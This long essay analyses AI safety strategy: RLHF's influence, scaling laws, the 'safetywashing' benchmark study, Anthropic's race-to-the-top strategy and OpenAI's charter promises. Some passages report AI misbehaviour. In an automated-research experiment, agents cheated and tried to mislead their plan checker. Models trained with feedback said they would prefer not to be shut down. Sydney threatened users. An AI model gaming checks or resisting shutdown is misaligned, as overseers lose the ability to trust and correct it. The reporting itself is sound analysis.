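The dispute depends heavily on how well OpenAI could have done with only the first step of the recipe, training GPT-3 on good examples. When Ouyang and colleagues compared the two approaches, their contractors preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time to a model that had only imitated people. This substantial improvement counts against Christiano's "nearly as well", but the comparison didn't test whether the public would have ignored a free chatbot trained only on examples if no better one existed.

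A sort of natural experiment came in February 2023, when Microsoft released a Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, that insulted and threatened some users. Habryka believed, based on another commenter's guess, that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and he called the result "economically unviable". Someone replied that Microsoft had probably just trained it badly, because Sydney repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. RLHF may do more to prevent terrible answers than to improve ordinary ones, and a large company afraid of embarrassment would pay a lot for that protection.

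The benefits are uncertain too. Christiano wanted RLHF to lead to stronger methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. He admitted that this required models about a hundred times larger than he had expected. He considered this the strongest argument that his work hadn't had much impact, since researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked on something else in the meantime. RLHF probably sped up AI development by weeks rather than years, but the head start it gave safety research may have been less valuable than he had hoped.

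### The people who scaled up GPT

Christiano wrote that if safety-minded people had done harm, it was by helping to train language models in the first place. He thought this was a better argument than the one critics were making.

The journalist Karen Hao tells much of this story in her book on OpenAI. Alec Radford, who wasn't part of the safety group, built GPT-1. Amodei, who was overseeing safety work, wanted a model that people could talk to about their values. GPT-1 was too weak for that, so he and Radford worked together on GPT-2. In April 2019 OpenAI showed a larger version of GPT-2 to Bill Gates, the last important doubter at Microsoft, and persuaded him enough for Microsoft's first $1 billion investment to go ahead.

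Amodei wanted to use all ten thousand chips in the supercomputer Microsoft was providing for GPT-3, at a time when a few dozen chips counted as a lot. Some colleagues suggested growing more gradually. He argued that OpenAI should scale up as fast as it could but not release the result immediately, which would give it a lead and time to make the model safe.

In January 2020 he and several colleagues also published their "scaling laws", which predict how a language model improves as it gets more computing power, data and parameters. They found that the model's prediction error falls in proportion to *N*^(−0.076), where *N* is the number of parameters, as long as data and computing power are not in short supply. Ten times as many parameters therefore cut the error by about 16%, and a hundred times as many cut it by 30%. These reductions sound modest, but they were predictable, so any company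 with enough money could count on a bigger model being better. Four of Anthropic's seven founders co-wrote the paper.

Geoffrey Irving, who had led OpenAI's work on RLHF for language models, moved to DeepMind in October 2019 and circulated a memo there in favor of scaling up language models. After GPT-3 came out, DeepMind put more resources into them.

Defenders can reply that Ilya Sutskever, Greg Brockman and Sam Altman all wanted the big model as well, for their own reasons, and that Google had invented the underlying design. Hao thinks no other company would have spent so much so early. She reports that Google's leaders rejected a proposal to pool their computing power for one giant model until ChatGPT frightened them. But Google trained a large language model before ChatGPT came out, which suggests its leaders were less reluctant than this makes them sound.

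One critic guesses that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, though nobody has a good way to check this. The charge of speeding up AI is still much stronger here than for RLHF, because Amodei and his colleagues chose the faster of two options to get ahead, then published what they had learned about why larger models perform better. If they hadn't, someone else would surely have found the scaling laws eventually, but perhaps not a group that already had ten thousand chips and a sponsor.

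### Which safety tests track capability

The argument between Christiano and Habryka may never be settled, because nobody can rerun the years before ChatGPT. Researchers can more easily test whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) was the first paper to check this systematically.

They collected the scores of several dozen language models on twelve standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. After putting the tests on a common scale, they found the weighted combination of scores that varied most across the models (the first principal component). Each model's value on this combination is its capabilities score. Among models tuned for chat, the combination accounted for about 71% of the variation in test scores, so models that do well on one test usually do well on the rest.

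They then ranked the same models on each safety test and compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation,

1 − 6∑*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models come first to fifth in capability, and the safety ranking swaps the top two and the bottom two. Four models are then off by one place, and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 80%. Identical rankings give 100% and reversed ones −100%. For comparison, the capability tests have an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, and Ren and colleagues call anything below 40% low.

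| Safety test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people would like | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Refusing disguised harmful requests | −31.4% |
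| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving decently in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just agreeing with the user | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the safety tests mostly tracked capability. A company could raise its scores on these tests by training a bigger model and then announce that its AI had become safer. More capable models tended to do better on tests of what a model knows, such as its knowledge of ethics, but worse on some tests of how it behaves, such as whether it flatters people.

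The choice of calibration measure can greatly affect how closely results track accuracy. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, where lower is better. A model that always says 60% and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that always says 90% and is right 90% of the time. But the first scores 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and the second 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, because the second model gets more answers right. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found a 95.5% correlation between Brier scores and accuracy. The correlation fell to 20.1% when they used a measure of calibration alone.

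A high correlation between safety scores and capability suggests that the safety problem will shrink as models grow, so safety researchers should perhaps work on something else. But the property being measured can still be important. Truthful AI is worth having even if bigger models are more truthful. A low correlation doesn't show that a test is good, because random scores would also produce one. And the companies with the most computing power may also do the most safety training, in which case safety and capability would rise together without one causing the other.

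Comparing different models also can't show whether a particular safety method works. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, one of the tests whose scores track capability. But Ouyang and colleagues built InstructGPT from GPT-3 itself, so a larger model can't explain the improvement. Ren and colleagues know that researchers can hold the model constant but don't trust them to keep doing so once a test becomes popular.

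Later studies mostly support the distinction between knowledge and behaviour. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether AI agents will use dangerous capabilities, found that a model's safety and its popularity with users had a correlation of only about 0.10 (10% on Ren and colleagues' scale). *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) cites a similar result for honesty from MASK, a test that separates lying from being wrong.

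The evidence on AI agents is less settled. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a correlation of −0.44 between capability and its misalignment measure among 21 models, but only −0.16 in an expanded group of 40. The second figure's margin of error included the first, so the link may not have weakened. Models with similar capability scores also differed in safety by developer, which gives some support to the claim that it matters who builds them.

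A newer problem is that a model's results on one safety test often don't predict its results on another. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused Ren and colleagues' data to compare the tests that don't track capability, and found that, apart from the three jailbreak tests, many were barely correlated. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) examined 134 models and found that eight safety tests measured three separate abilities. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) covered 56 tests. Those meant to measure the same capability were consistently correlated, but tests of refusal, bias or detecting unsafe content often had near-zero or even negative correlations with each other. The study doesn't attribute this to bad design, since something like bias may have many unrelated parts.

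That gives companies another way to look good. Suppose a new model is no safer than the last one, and has an even chance of scoring higher on each of three unrelated tests. The chance that it improves on at least one is 1 − (½)³, or 87.5%. A company that reports only its best result can usually announce progress, even if none of the tests is related to capability.

### Safety work as publicity

People use "safetywashing" to mean two things. A researcher may honestly believe she is working on safety when her test measures capability. A company may also use safety work to improve its image, whether the research is excellent or bad. Ren and colleagues' correlations are evidence of the honest mistake, but they can't show anyone's motives.

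Ren and colleagues accuse companies of seeking publicity. For example, Google DeepMind reported better results on part of a bias test called BBQ as a safety improvement. In that part, the text tells the model the right answer, and the test's creators had included it only for comparison. Scores on it have a 76.8% correlation with capability. The company claimed credit it hadn't earned, though perhaps through carelessness. Ren and colleagues also think that work by well-known safety teams gets the safety label almost automatically, and that researchers describe capability work as safety to win grants.

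Some critics go further and say AI companies fund safety projects only while they are cheap, and drop them when they would delay a product. Anthropic's six-week delay of a training run in late 2026 is a small piece of evidence against this. Safety staff have also replied that a company looking for good publicity would do better to spend the money on curing cancer. They add that a laboratory is much more willing to give up 5% of its computing power than to accept a delay, and that 5% is enough for a lot of research.

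Companies also publish safety findings that can make them look bad. Anthropic reported that its own models, after training with human feedback, said they would prefer not to be shut down. Commenters on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* discussed this result. Marketing departments in most industries would leave out such a finding. It is less clear that an AI company would want to, because investors can also see a frightening result as evidence that its product is powerful.

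The best evidence that a company is sincere about safety would be that it regularly gave up sales or speed for it. Research papers are weak evidence, since publishing one sacrifices very little compared with delaying a product. But a good safety method is just as useful to the people who adopt it, even if the company developed it for cynical reasons.

### Whether safety researchers need to build frontier models

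Anthropic justifies joining the race by arguing that safety research needs frontier models and that renting access to someone else's isn't enough. An August 2026 experiment, conducted partly by Anthropic researchers, shows roughly how far outsiders could get.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents do alignment research by themselves. The researchers chose ten known faults, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks, and small open models that showed them. For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing and trying training methods, and sharing their results. Each attempt could use one chip for about half an hour. The agents weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or train on the tests.

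The agents tried to raise a score based on three to five safety tests. For each test, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the distance to a perfect result a method covered, so going from 60% to 80% covers half. They then took the geometric mean, which penalizes uneven results. A method that covers 50% of the distance on one test and 2% on another gets √(0.5 × 0.02), or 10%, while an ordinary average would be 26%. They threw out any method that clearly made the model worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. Ren and colleagues wanted this sort of control, because a method can't score well by making the model smarter.

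For all ten faults, the best method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly held up when another AI system tried to provoke the bad behaviour in conversation. But they were far from complete. In several runs on flattery, the agents got between 17% and 29% of the way to a full fix.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the faults. The agents overtook the best human idea in 6.4 hours on average. The comparison was unfair, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the humans got one attempt each, while the agents' result was the best of about 150. Starting the agents with a human idea didn't help them.

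The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 cases. Mostly they resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance, but eight times they tried to mislead the program that checked their plans. The checker ran on the same Claude model as the agents, so it may have shared some of their blind spots.

Outsiders could have done nearly all of this. The small models are free to download, the code is public, and anyone can pay to use Claude. At the reported $4 an hour per agent, running five agents for the full 48 hours cost $960 plus chip rental, which a university could afford.

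One part did need a laboratory's cooperation, because Anthropic doesn't give the public unfinished versions of Claude. Chen and colleagues had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, write training data to fix all ten faults in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% for alignment, against 72% for the version Anthropic released. The agent had been working to raise that same score, so 65% probably overstates the early version's alignment, but the experiment is a much better guide to frontier models than one on a small model.

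However, it could lend them to outside researchers. Safety research sometimes requires access to a frontier model's internals, but the researchers' employer doesn't have to be the company that built the model. Anthropic's argument is strongest if the other developers would refuse such access, which they might.

The experiment also covered only faults that researchers already know how to measure. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that much alignment research consists of vague questions whose answers are hard to check. AI agents could then produce a convincing case that the next model is safe, but one that contains a mistake neither they nor humans notice. Irving, who once led OpenAI's work on RLHF for language models, is a co-author.

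The agents' method isn't specific to safety, either. Someone could replace the flattery tests with programming tests and keep most of the system unchanged. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability, because it is easier to tell whether a program runs than whether a model will behave well over several days of work.

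## Anthropic: staying at the frontier to raise rivals' standards

Researchers who can't count on access to the internals of other companies' models can start a company that has its own models. Dario Amodei did this in 2021 with six other former OpenAI employees, several of whom had worked on GPT-3.

Accounts of why they left differ. According to *Anthropic AI*, by the software designer Matuschak, two people familiar with the split told the Financial Times that it followed differences over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion. Amodei has since denied leaving over the Microsoft deal or over selling the technology. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that the disagreement was about how to do these things, and that it was more productive to pursue his own vision with people he trusted than to argue with someone else's.

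So the founders weren't avoiding scale or business. At OpenAI, Amodei had wanted to build the largest possible model quickly and then hold it back from release. Within about a year of starting Anthropic, he had a chance to do that there.

### The founding case

Anthropic explained its strategy in March 2023. It argued that somebody has to study large models directly and get new safety methods into working systems quickly, and that the latter takes an organization that knows how to build such systems.

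How much good this does depends on how hard alignment turns out to be, and Anthropic described three possibilities. If alignment is easy, existing methods are nearly enough, and what Anthropic does matters less. If it is hard but solvable, Anthropic's main job is to find safe ways of training AI and spread them. If it is practically impossible, the job is to prove this and "sound the alarm" so that the world can stop. Anthropic wrote that it should act as though it might be in the last situation until it had enough evidence that it wasn't.

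The case for being a frontier company is therefore strongest in the middle scenario. In the worst scenario, frontier models would help Anthropic prove the danger, but the company would have to tell its customers and investors that its product shouldn't exist.

In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the essay, Matuschak found it unpersuasive for a related reason. Anthropic hadn't discussed incentives, although its founders, funders and employees would all face strong ones to speed up. It also hadn't explained why other laboratories would pay attention to its published safety work.

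### Keeping Claude back in 2022

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. In March 2023, three months after ChatGPT came out, Anthropic wrote that it had begun to offer Claude to users because the gap between Claude and the best public systems had shrunk.

Anthropic showed real restraint in giving up the chance to launch the first famous chatbot, though a little-known start-up might not have had ChatGPT's success. If it would have had that success, its decision delayed the boom by around half a year, until OpenAI released a chatbot of its own, as any rival could have done.

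After talking with Amodei, several people thought such restraint was company policy. Dustin Moskovitz, who invested in the first round, believed Anthropic had an explicit policy of not advancing the frontier. Nishad Singh, an executive at FTX, had the same impression. The pseudonymous writer Gwern understood from a conversation with Amodei in October 2022 that Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for research but release only second-best ones, waiting for a competitor to go first. Anthropic's leaders also said publicly, in an early interview, that the company shouldn't be "racing ahead".

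The first two versions of Claude fitted that description, but Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, didn't. Anthropic advertised it as better than its rivals' best models on most of the usual tests. That month Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, said the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's published rules on safeguards, had replaced an earlier strategy of thinking carefully about when to release. Some employees later said that staying behind had once been a priority but never a commitment.

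These accounts are all people's memories of private conversations, so they can't show whether Amodei made a promise or only described a plan. But at least two of the listeners represented early investors, who could reasonably expect to be told if the plan changed. Critics say Anthropic never announced that the plan had changed.

The policy they described had some merit, since in the extended two-team race model a careful team also does more good in second place.

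### Whether Anthropic sped up its rivals

The best evidence that Anthropic hurried a competitor concerns the period before it had released anything. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in November 2023 that rumors of an Anthropic chatbot spread inside OpenAI in autumn 2022, shortly before OpenAI's leaders told staff to launch a chatbot within weeks. They also described the rivalry as personal. Anthropic was deliberately holding its model back, but the rumors may have helped prompt the release of ChatGPT.

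It probably wasn't the only reason, since OpenAI's executives also wanted feedback from users. GPT-4 was already on the way, so the public might have gotten a similar product a few months later even without the rumors.

After 2022, the case rests mostly on inference. Anthropic released Claude Code, a command-line programming assistant, in February 2025. OpenAI released a similar tool that April, and Google released one in June. All three companies were already training models to write code, so the later releases may not have been imitation, though they look like it. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that competitive pressure had led OpenAI to cut the time for testing some models from months to days. Anthropic was one of several companies applying that pressure, and nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of it came from Anthropic.

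The evidence is even weaker for Google. It scrambled in late 2022 in response to ChatGPT. It is also a large investor in Anthropic and gains when Claude sells well, so Anthropic is less of a threat to it than OpenAI is.

Amodei once had a chance to reduce the number of competitors. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, it offered Amodei the job of chief executive or a merger of the two companies, and he declined both. Dubach (2026) writes in *Two Anthropics* that Amodei could not have given up more to show his sincerity. But the refusal can also count against him, because most of the race models predict that fewer competitors are safer, and a merger would have combined two of the leading laboratories. He might have gained very little by accepting, since nearly all of OpenAI's staff were soon threatening to leave for Microsoft.

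### How the race to the top is supposed to work

Amodei uses "race to the top" to mean showing that responsible practices are possible and spreading them through something like market forces. This is different from arguing that careful people should build AI before careless people do. The pressure on rivals can come from published methods, competition for recruits, and customers. Lawmakers can also require every company to do what one has shown to be workable.

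In November 2026 he conceded that the strategy has a drawback. It works better for the company in the lead, he wrote, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He added in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent for companies further back.

Even if leading gives Anthropic more influence, it doesn't follow that Anthropic should lead. Suppose that in a close second place, its example lowers the chance of catastrophe by three percentage points, while the competition it adds raises it by two. In first place, its example lowers the chance by four points, but the added competition raises it by four. Anthropic's influence is greatest in first place, as Amodei says, but its net effect is to lower the risk by one point in second place and not at all in first. To justify taking the lead, the benefit of the extra influence has to outweigh the harm of the extra competition, unless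 the lead is valuable for some other reason, such as making it more likely that the most dangerous system is Anthropic's own. Nobody has measured either effect, but it is possible to examine each way Anthropic is supposed to influence its rivals.

#### Published methods

The best evidence that rivals imitated Anthropic comes from its published research. In December 2022 Anthropic published Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticizes and rewrites its own answers according to a list of written principles. An AI system, rather than paid contractors, then ranks answers for harmlessness. Google researchers built on the method in 2023. After Anthropic showed promising results with sparse autoencoders, a technique for finding recognizable concepts inside a model, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published work on them in 2024. A separate group had published a similar result slightly before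 Anthropic did, so the idea would have spread anyway, though perhaps less quickly.

But spreading a safety method can also spread capabilities. Anthropic itself listed Constitutional AI among the early signs of AI speeding up AI research, because the method reduces the need for human feedback. Anthropic mostly doesn't publish its capability research for fear of accelerating the field, but a method can be both safety and capability research.

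#### Recruits

Amodei says that many of the people Anthropic hires choose it because of some responsible practice. He asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and says those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice after hearing this a few times.

It is a clever use of the job market, and quite believable, since top researchers are scarce and companies compete hard for them. But the only evidence is Amodei's own account, in which he names no companies or practices. thezvi likes the idea but worries that applicants may praise a practice to show that they fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead competitors about what attracts recruits.

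Hiring people who care about safety also takes them away from other labs. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI, and John Schulman both left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024. OpenAI may have become more eager to keep researchers like them, but it also lost two people who could have argued for caution from inside.

#### Customers

Amodei says only that something similar sometimes happens with customers. His own examples suggest that customers can also push companies to be less cautious. To keep anyone from getting help with a weapon, Anthropic blocks so many biology questions that biologists joke about it. A less cautious model is better for a biologist with an innocent question, and Amodei wrote in his reply to Nathan Calvin, which thezvi reproduces, that competitors sometimes sell against Anthropic by advertising more permissive models.

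The US Department of Defense went further, labeling Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to loosen its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to Dubach. A federal judge temporarily blocked the punishment in March 2026. Anthropic's sales have still grown enormously, so caution doesn't seem to drive most buyers away, but that growth is far from proof that buyers give rivals a financial reason to be cautious too.

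### Who copied the safety framework

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is the usual example of the race to the top. It tied particular safeguards to particular levels of capability, and other companies later published policies with the same basic structure.

| Company | First framework | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Britain was preparing an AI safety summit and asking companies for their safety policies |
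| OpenAI | December 2023 | The summit had taken place the month before |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | A second summit opened in Seoul four days later |
| Meta | February 2025 | The deadline that companies had accepted in Seoul |
| xAI (draft) | February 2025 | The same deadline |

The order fits Amodei's story, and the title of *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (Amodei, 2023) indicates that he promoted the policy in person. But governments were pressing all of these companies at the same time. Dubach points out that the similar frameworks at OpenAI and DeepMind may be parallel responses to that pressure, which makes Anthropic's claim harder to test than it looks.

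Outside pressure best explains why Meta and xAI published policies. They did so seventeen months after Anthropic, in the month they had promised governments they would. OpenAI is the company Anthropic most likely influenced directly, since it followed within three months, though it had announced in October 2023 that it was already working on a policy. METR, then under another name, had also been promoting the idea to AI companies, so it wasn't purely Anthropic's.

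Anthropic probably did shape what governments asked for, because a minister can much more easily ask for a document that one company has already written. If so, the company's example and government pressure worked together, and it would be a mistake to try to divide the credit between them. But the format was mainly what spread. A framework can have the right headings and still let a company do what it already planned, and Anthropic has since withdrawn its own promise to pause.

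A company can also lower standards at the rivals that imitate it. California now requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, and Anthropic wrote one to comply with the law, separate from its RSP. thezvi takes this as a sign that companies will submit one framework for the law and have another "for real". Calvin complained that Anthropic was the first to do this, and that the legal version had no binding rules about using models inside the company.

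A more recent case is easier to trace. In September 2026 Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and OpenAI clearly followed with the same promise. But thezvi reports that neither has given evaluators quite that much access, because both have trade secrets to protect.

### For and against regulation

Anthropic's record on AI legislation is mixed and has changed over time. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and would originally have let the state sue them over bad practices before any harm occurred. Anthropic opposed this early enforcement and a proposed new state agency, arguing that nobody yet knew the best practices well enough to enforce them. After legislators accepted most of the changes it wanted, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits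 probably outweighed its drawbacks, but never formally endorsed the bill. The governor vetoed it.

Critics accuse Anthropic of having tried to kill SB 1047 while telling its staff that it was broadly in favor. OpenAI opposed the bill outright, whereas Anthropic's final letter made it harder for opponents to claim that the whole industry thought the bill unworkable. Still, Anthropic wanted binding rules for everybody, and it gave only lukewarm help to a bill that would have provided some.

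Anthropic did endorse California's next attempt, SB 53, which became law in September 2025. The law makes large developers publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger version and took a political risk by supporting the bill at all. That same year, however, co-founder Jack Clark criticized a similar New York bill, the RAISE Act, warning that its fines could hurt smaller companies. The bill covered only developers that spent more than $100 million on computing power for their models.

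Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reports that by May 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed an Illinois bill that repeated the disclosure rules of SB 53 and added outside audits. This is a considerable change from 2024, and the kind a race to the top should produce. Transformer also notes that the endorsements suggest the companies didn't expect the rules to be a burden. Laws that copy what the leading companies already do are easy for them to support, but they can still be useful because they bind less careful companies and make it harder for the leaders to backslide.

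### What the Mythos delay cost and achieved

By February 2026, Anthropic had its Mythos models, which are unusually good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses, but it didn't make them generally available until June. In the meantime, it offered them only to a small group of partners working on cyber defense while it built stronger safeguards against misuse. Amodei wrote of the delay, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (Constantin, 2026, *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top*).

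He didn't put a number on the lost revenue. By waiting, Anthropic gave up time when it could have sold a better model than anyone else's. If its lead was six months, for instance, a four-month wait left two months to sell the model widely before rivals caught up. Anthropic could keep training its next models while it waited, so the delay reduced sales more than it slowed research.

Amodei says that, in return, many companies secured their systems before such capabilities became widely available. That is plausible, since a defender who finds a flaw before an attacker does can fix it permanently, but it is again the company's own assessment. Constantin reports that by October Anthropic thought the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Defenders therefore had roughly eight months before a Chinese developer came close, and for about half of that only Anthropic's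 chosen partners could use a Mythos model.

The new safeguards didn't satisfy the American government, which used export controls on 12 June, soon after the general release, to shut down access to Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5. According to thezvi's *AI #173*, officials worried that users could get around Fable's safeguards, essentially by asking it to fix insecure code, which weaker models could also do. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and access returned the next day, according to The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

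The delay cost Anthropic sales, so it is good evidence of sincerity, but it is weaker evidence that a careful company can slow the field. Dubach suggests testing the race to the top by comparing how fast capabilities and safety practices spread, and judged in May 2026 that capabilities were spreading faster. The arrival of a nearly equal Chinese model five months later supports his judgment.

### Calvin's charges and Amodei's defense

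In October 2026, Calvin, the chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, set out the case against Anthropic in response to its draft of a federal AI law. The draft would let the government block a model only for an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). On 19 October, Calvin wrote that the company still wasn't addressing the central issue. Amodei replied at length two days later. The table is based on thezvi's summary.

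| Calvin's charge | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a team designing its own chips | Ordinary business, from before his call to slow the frontier |
| It has made deals for $500 billion of computing power | The same |
| Claude now "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks | The same |
| It spends heavily on computing power to speed up AI research | The same |
| It dropped its commitment to slow or stop on its own | The company needed flexibility |
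| It wrote a weaker framework to comply with the law | The company needed flexibility |
| It told Congress that Claude's hacking of outsiders was best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, then retreated from this | Anthropic could have handled it better |
| It commented that "you can't do safety from second place" | Anthropic could have handled it better |
| Its draft bill would override parts of state law and set a very high bar for blocking a model | Anthropic could have handled it better |

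The answer to the first four charges is the least satisfying. Designing chips and automating research are ordinary business for a frontier company, but critics say that this ordinary business is what makes the race dangerous. A company also can't stay at the frontier without doing these things, so anyone who accepts Amodei's strategy has already accepted them.

Calvin's list attributes the remark about second place to Anthropic, without naming a speaker. It came after the White House accord on AI safety in late September. Outside the White House that day, Amodei told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins" and "we can win safe", according to NDTV Profit's *'Incredible Benefits' To 'Real Risks'* (2026). In 2022, people close to the company had understood that it meant to release its models from second place. The remark also goes further than Amodei's footnote a few weeks later, which allowed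 that the race to the top works for a company that isn't in the lead.

Amodei replied with nine decisions from the past year that he said had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer. He cited the company's support for SB 53, its clash with the Department of Defense, and his own June essay calling for government power to block models. On China, he cited its support for controls on chip exports and its refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control. The others were its strict biology filters, the Mythos delay, its long public reports on risk, and the gift of 5% of its shares to its own public benefit fund. He acknowledged that people could suggest an ulterior motive for each. thezvi accepts that the costs were substantial and doesn't suspect a scheme, but thinks that in several cases Anthropic had to act as it did for other reasons.

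The two lists mostly concern different questions, since a company can make real sacrifices every year and still speed up the whole field. Amodei's list is good evidence that Anthropic will give up money for things it believes in. Calvin's is mostly about whether Anthropic is speeding up the race and keeping itself free to continue. Of Amodei's nine decisions, only the Mythos delay held back a frontier model, and the measures against China are meant partly to preserve a lead.

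### A race to an inadequate standard

thezvi thinks the tradeoff would be bad even if every channel worked and all of Anthropic's rivals adopted its practices. Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence to lead a second race towards higher standards, and its example encourages others to join both. If even the highest standards are "woefully inadequate", the result is faster AI development without adequate safety.

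Whether that is right depends on how much partial improvements in safety reduce risk. If each one removes a little, then raising every company from poor to mediocre is worth a lot, even if none becomes good. But partial improvements may do little to keep a superhuman system from escaping control, just as a bridge that reaches two-thirds of the way across a canyon is no better than one that reaches a third. In that case, the lost time matters more.

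Amodei believes that AI can be built safely and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. thezvi objects that Amodei explains neither why he believes this nor how he would find out that he was wrong. Earlier, in July 2025, Amodei said he saw "absolutely no evidence" for the claim that people would have no way to control the technology. That is hard to reconcile with the rule in Anthropic's three scenarios from 2023 of acting as though the worst case might be true.

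Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had studied AI risk at Open Philanthropy, agreed with much of the criticism and joined Anthropic anyway. Explaining his decision in November 2025, he gave AI a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and wrote that Anthropic might play an important part in that. He didn't think any developer had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, or that a private company should be able to impose such a risk on everybody. He joined because he thought he could do useful work there, helping to design Claude's character and the document that describes how it should behave.

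Carlsmith's argument is about one person's job, so it has to assume much less than Amodei's. If Anthropic will train Claude with or without him, he can improve Claude and still think the world would be wiser not to build its successors yet. As with other such arguments, its weakness is that many of Anthropic's staff could reason the same way. Respected people who join also make it easier to recruit others, including people who will work on making Claude more capable. But Carlsmith didn't claim that the company's good intentions made the risk acceptable, and he supported efforts to keep any company from being able to take it.

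## Promises that were to be kept later: computing power, profit caps and pauses

Besides professing good intentions, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to take specific steps for safety later. OpenAI said it would help a safer rival instead of racing it, limit its investors' profits, and provide chips for research on controlling superhuman AI. Anthropic said it would stop training new models if its safeguards fell behind. Anyone who believed these promises had a reason to accept more racing in the meantime.

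### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 charter, published when it was still purely a nonprofit, OpenAI wrote that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocating for safety wouldn't be enough. It also worried that late-stage development could become a race with no time for precautions, so it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building general AI first. It would settle the details case by case, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

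Five years later, in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman cited the clause as part of a structure meant to give the company an interest in a good outcome.

OpenAI alone would decide whether the clause applied. If it thought a careful rival had a 60% chance of building general AI within two years, that would meet the suggested trigger. But if OpenAI gave itself a 65% chance, it could reasonably say that the rival wasn't going to get there first. In a close race, several companies can honestly believe they are ahead. The clause also applies only to a rival that OpenAI trusts to be careful, however far ahead a careless one might be, and OpenAI exists largely because its founders didn't trust the laboratory that was ahead of them.

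OpenAI has never publicly invoked the clause. Its board did offer Anthropic a merger in November 2023, but it was looking for someone to replace Altman at the time.

In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that leave out its 2018 charter's promise to step aside, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* also describes a shift of focus since 2018, towards the economic benefits of AI and how to share them. OpenAI hasn't withdrawn the promise, and the charter containing it was still on the company's website that June.

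OpenAI could argue that the clause was written for a time with only one or two serious projects. If one of five competing companies stops competing to help another, four are still racing. This is a fair point, and Altman gave the same reason for dropping the limit on investors' profits.

### From a profit cap to a shareholding

When OpenAI began taking investors' money in 2019, it capped their returns. The first investors could get back at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Altman explained in his 2023 essay that without a cap, shareholders might want the company to chase unlimited profit and "risk deploying something potentially catastrophically dangerous".

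In a hypothetical case, an investor puts $10 million into OpenAI and can earn at most $1 billion under the profit cap. If OpenAI waits until a system is safe, he earns $1 billion. If it rushes, he has an even chance of $5 billion or nothing, before the cap is applied. Without the cap, rushing is worth $2.5 billion to him on average, so he prefers it. With the cap, rushing is worth only $500 million on average, so he prefers to wait. But if all the payoffs were a tenth as large, he would never reach the cap and would prefer rushing with or without it. A cap this high restrains investors only once the company has become extremely profitable.

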